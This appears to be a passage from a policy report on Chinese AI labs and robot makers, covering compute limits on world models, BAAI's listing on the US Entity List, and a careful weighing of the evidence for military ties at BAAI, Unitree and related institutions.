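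It works badly for world models that learn fast motion from video, because the extra frames greatly increase the compute needed in the last row. Better compression would help. Emu3's tokenizer, for example, encodes four frames with the tokens otherwise needed for one, which would cut the 12 weeks at Horinger to three. But developers usually need many experiments to find a training recipe worth a full run, and no lab has Horinger to itself.

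BAAI and the Shanghai lab have also saved computing by building on models that Alibaba had already trained. The computing used in the labs' own training runs is therefore only part of what their robots depend on. In BAAI's own reasoning test, large general models beat a specialised robot model. A shortage of chips for general AI is therefore likely to hold back the models that control robots too, though less than it holds back chatbots.

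### BAAI on the Entity List

BAAI faces tighter restrictions than most Chinese labs. On 25 March 2025, the United States put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". The bureau says they "developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes".

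The bureau makes this accusation against both organisations together and does not say which of them developed the chips. Their listed addresses are on the same floor of the same building, in rooms B201C-1 and B201D-1. BAAI is much better known for models than for chips, so the part about chips may refer mainly to the company.

A committee of several US departments can add an organisation to the Entity List by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation threatens US interests. Removing one takes a unanimous vote. The published rule doesn't include the facts about BAAI, so outsiders can't check them. The committee may have good intelligence that it can't publish, or it may have read too much into ordinary research.

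BAAI denies the charge. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, it called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis". Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that BAAI demanded to be taken off the list and pointed to around 200 open models with nearly 600 million downloads. Cheng (2025) reports in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI also said its research was public and that it took part in international discussions of AI safety.

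BAAI is legally a non-profit, but it is hard to call it private when a city government and a ministry helped to found it. Its openness isn't much of a defence either, because anyone can download an open model, including an army. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, Meta's open model, though this was not taken as evidence that the American company worked for the military.

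Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI anything covered by US export rules, including some goods made abroad, and the bureau's default is to refuse. The requirement covers Jetson modules, which a robot start-up nearby may be able to buy without a licence. Openly published software generally falls outside the rules, so BAAI can still download models such as Cosmos.

The listing has had little visible effect on BAAI's research. BAAI has released most of its world models since then, starting with Emu3.5 seven months later. It may still have trained smaller models, run fewer experiments or paid more for computing than it otherwise would have, but a list of releases would not show this. The listing also makes BAAI's FlagOS software more valuable to the academy itself, because FlagOS runs models on different makes of chip.

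The damage to international contacts may be greater. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. BAAI also appears on Taiwan's control list for strategic high-tech goods, according to OpenSanctions' *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Robot companies and the military

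China's military wants humanoid robots. In September 2026 Baptista of Reuters described more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents on the subject. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued a tender for a humanoid in May 2025. Four months later, a notice with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main research university, was for a system to give a humanoid perception and dexterous hands. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 to collect and label data for humanoids.

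These notices are good evidence of demand, but Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone filled the first two tenders, or with which robots. Researchers at the defence university have also modelled an assault on a building by soldiers and six combat robots, using equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years. Reuters found no armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, promotes a remotely controllable humanoid called Fuxi for sentry duty and reconnaissance. China's defence ministry said in March that AI weapons should remain under human control.

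The most detailed evidence on commercial robot makers concerns Unitree. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, used procurement records and company filings to trace Unitree's sales to universities with military ties. Unitree's robots have also appeared in footage of PLA training. The company didn't answer Kharon's questions. In 2022, Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in a public pledge not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots.

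A robot sold to such a university might go to a military laboratory or to an ordinary engineering class. American universities, police departments and the US military have also bought Unitree robots, The Wire China found. According to Reuters, Unitree based its best-selling robot dogs on designs that the US military had helped to fund.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, saying the company "knowingly received assistance" from the Chinese government, according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese*. This list differs from the Entity List. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon list began as a way to "name and shame" companies and now also restricts Pentagon purchasing.

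The Jamestown Foundation's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration* cites Unitree's share prospectus, which lists 76 million yuan in tax benefits in the first nine months of 2025 and 32 million yuan in direct government grants since 2022. But the tax benefits are weak evidence of integration with the military, because they include a lower corporate tax rate and research deductions that many Chinese technology companies get.

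Membership of the same committee is even weaker evidence of military ties. *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) shows that MIIT's humanoid standards committee includes universities linked to the PLA and companies under US restrictions, such as Huawei and SenseTime. The military could use such a committee to get robots that suit its needs, but a robot maker has to take part if it wants a say in the rules for its own products.

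The broadest argument for military ties rests on "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. MERICS thinks the policy may make it increasingly hard for robot companies to avoid defence or police work, though many try to. This is a reason to look for such links at every company, but it doesn't show that any particular company has them.

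### The labs and the military

There is much less evidence about the labs. For BAAI, the main evidence is the US government's accusation, which is serious and specific but comes without published proof. The rule containing that accusation doesn't name the Shanghai AI Laboratory or BIGAI. The Reuters article doesn't mention any of the three labs, but it was about humanoids and could easily have left out military work on AI models. None of this rules out military work at any of the labs.

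Joint research also needs careful interpretation as evidence of military ties. Tsinghua, which worked with the Shanghai lab on its safety roadmap, also does defence research, as large technical universities in many countries do. A joint paper with a civilian robotics group at Tsinghua is weak evidence of military use, whereas a joint paper with the National University of Defense Technology on finding targets inside a building would be strong evidence.

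The labs' research could still be useful to the PLA, whether or not they intend it to be. The system requested in the 2025 notice needed perception and dexterity, as does a robot that fits pipette tips. A military user would have to adapt a laboratory model to cope with mud, smoke and attacks, but it could start from the models BAAI has already published.
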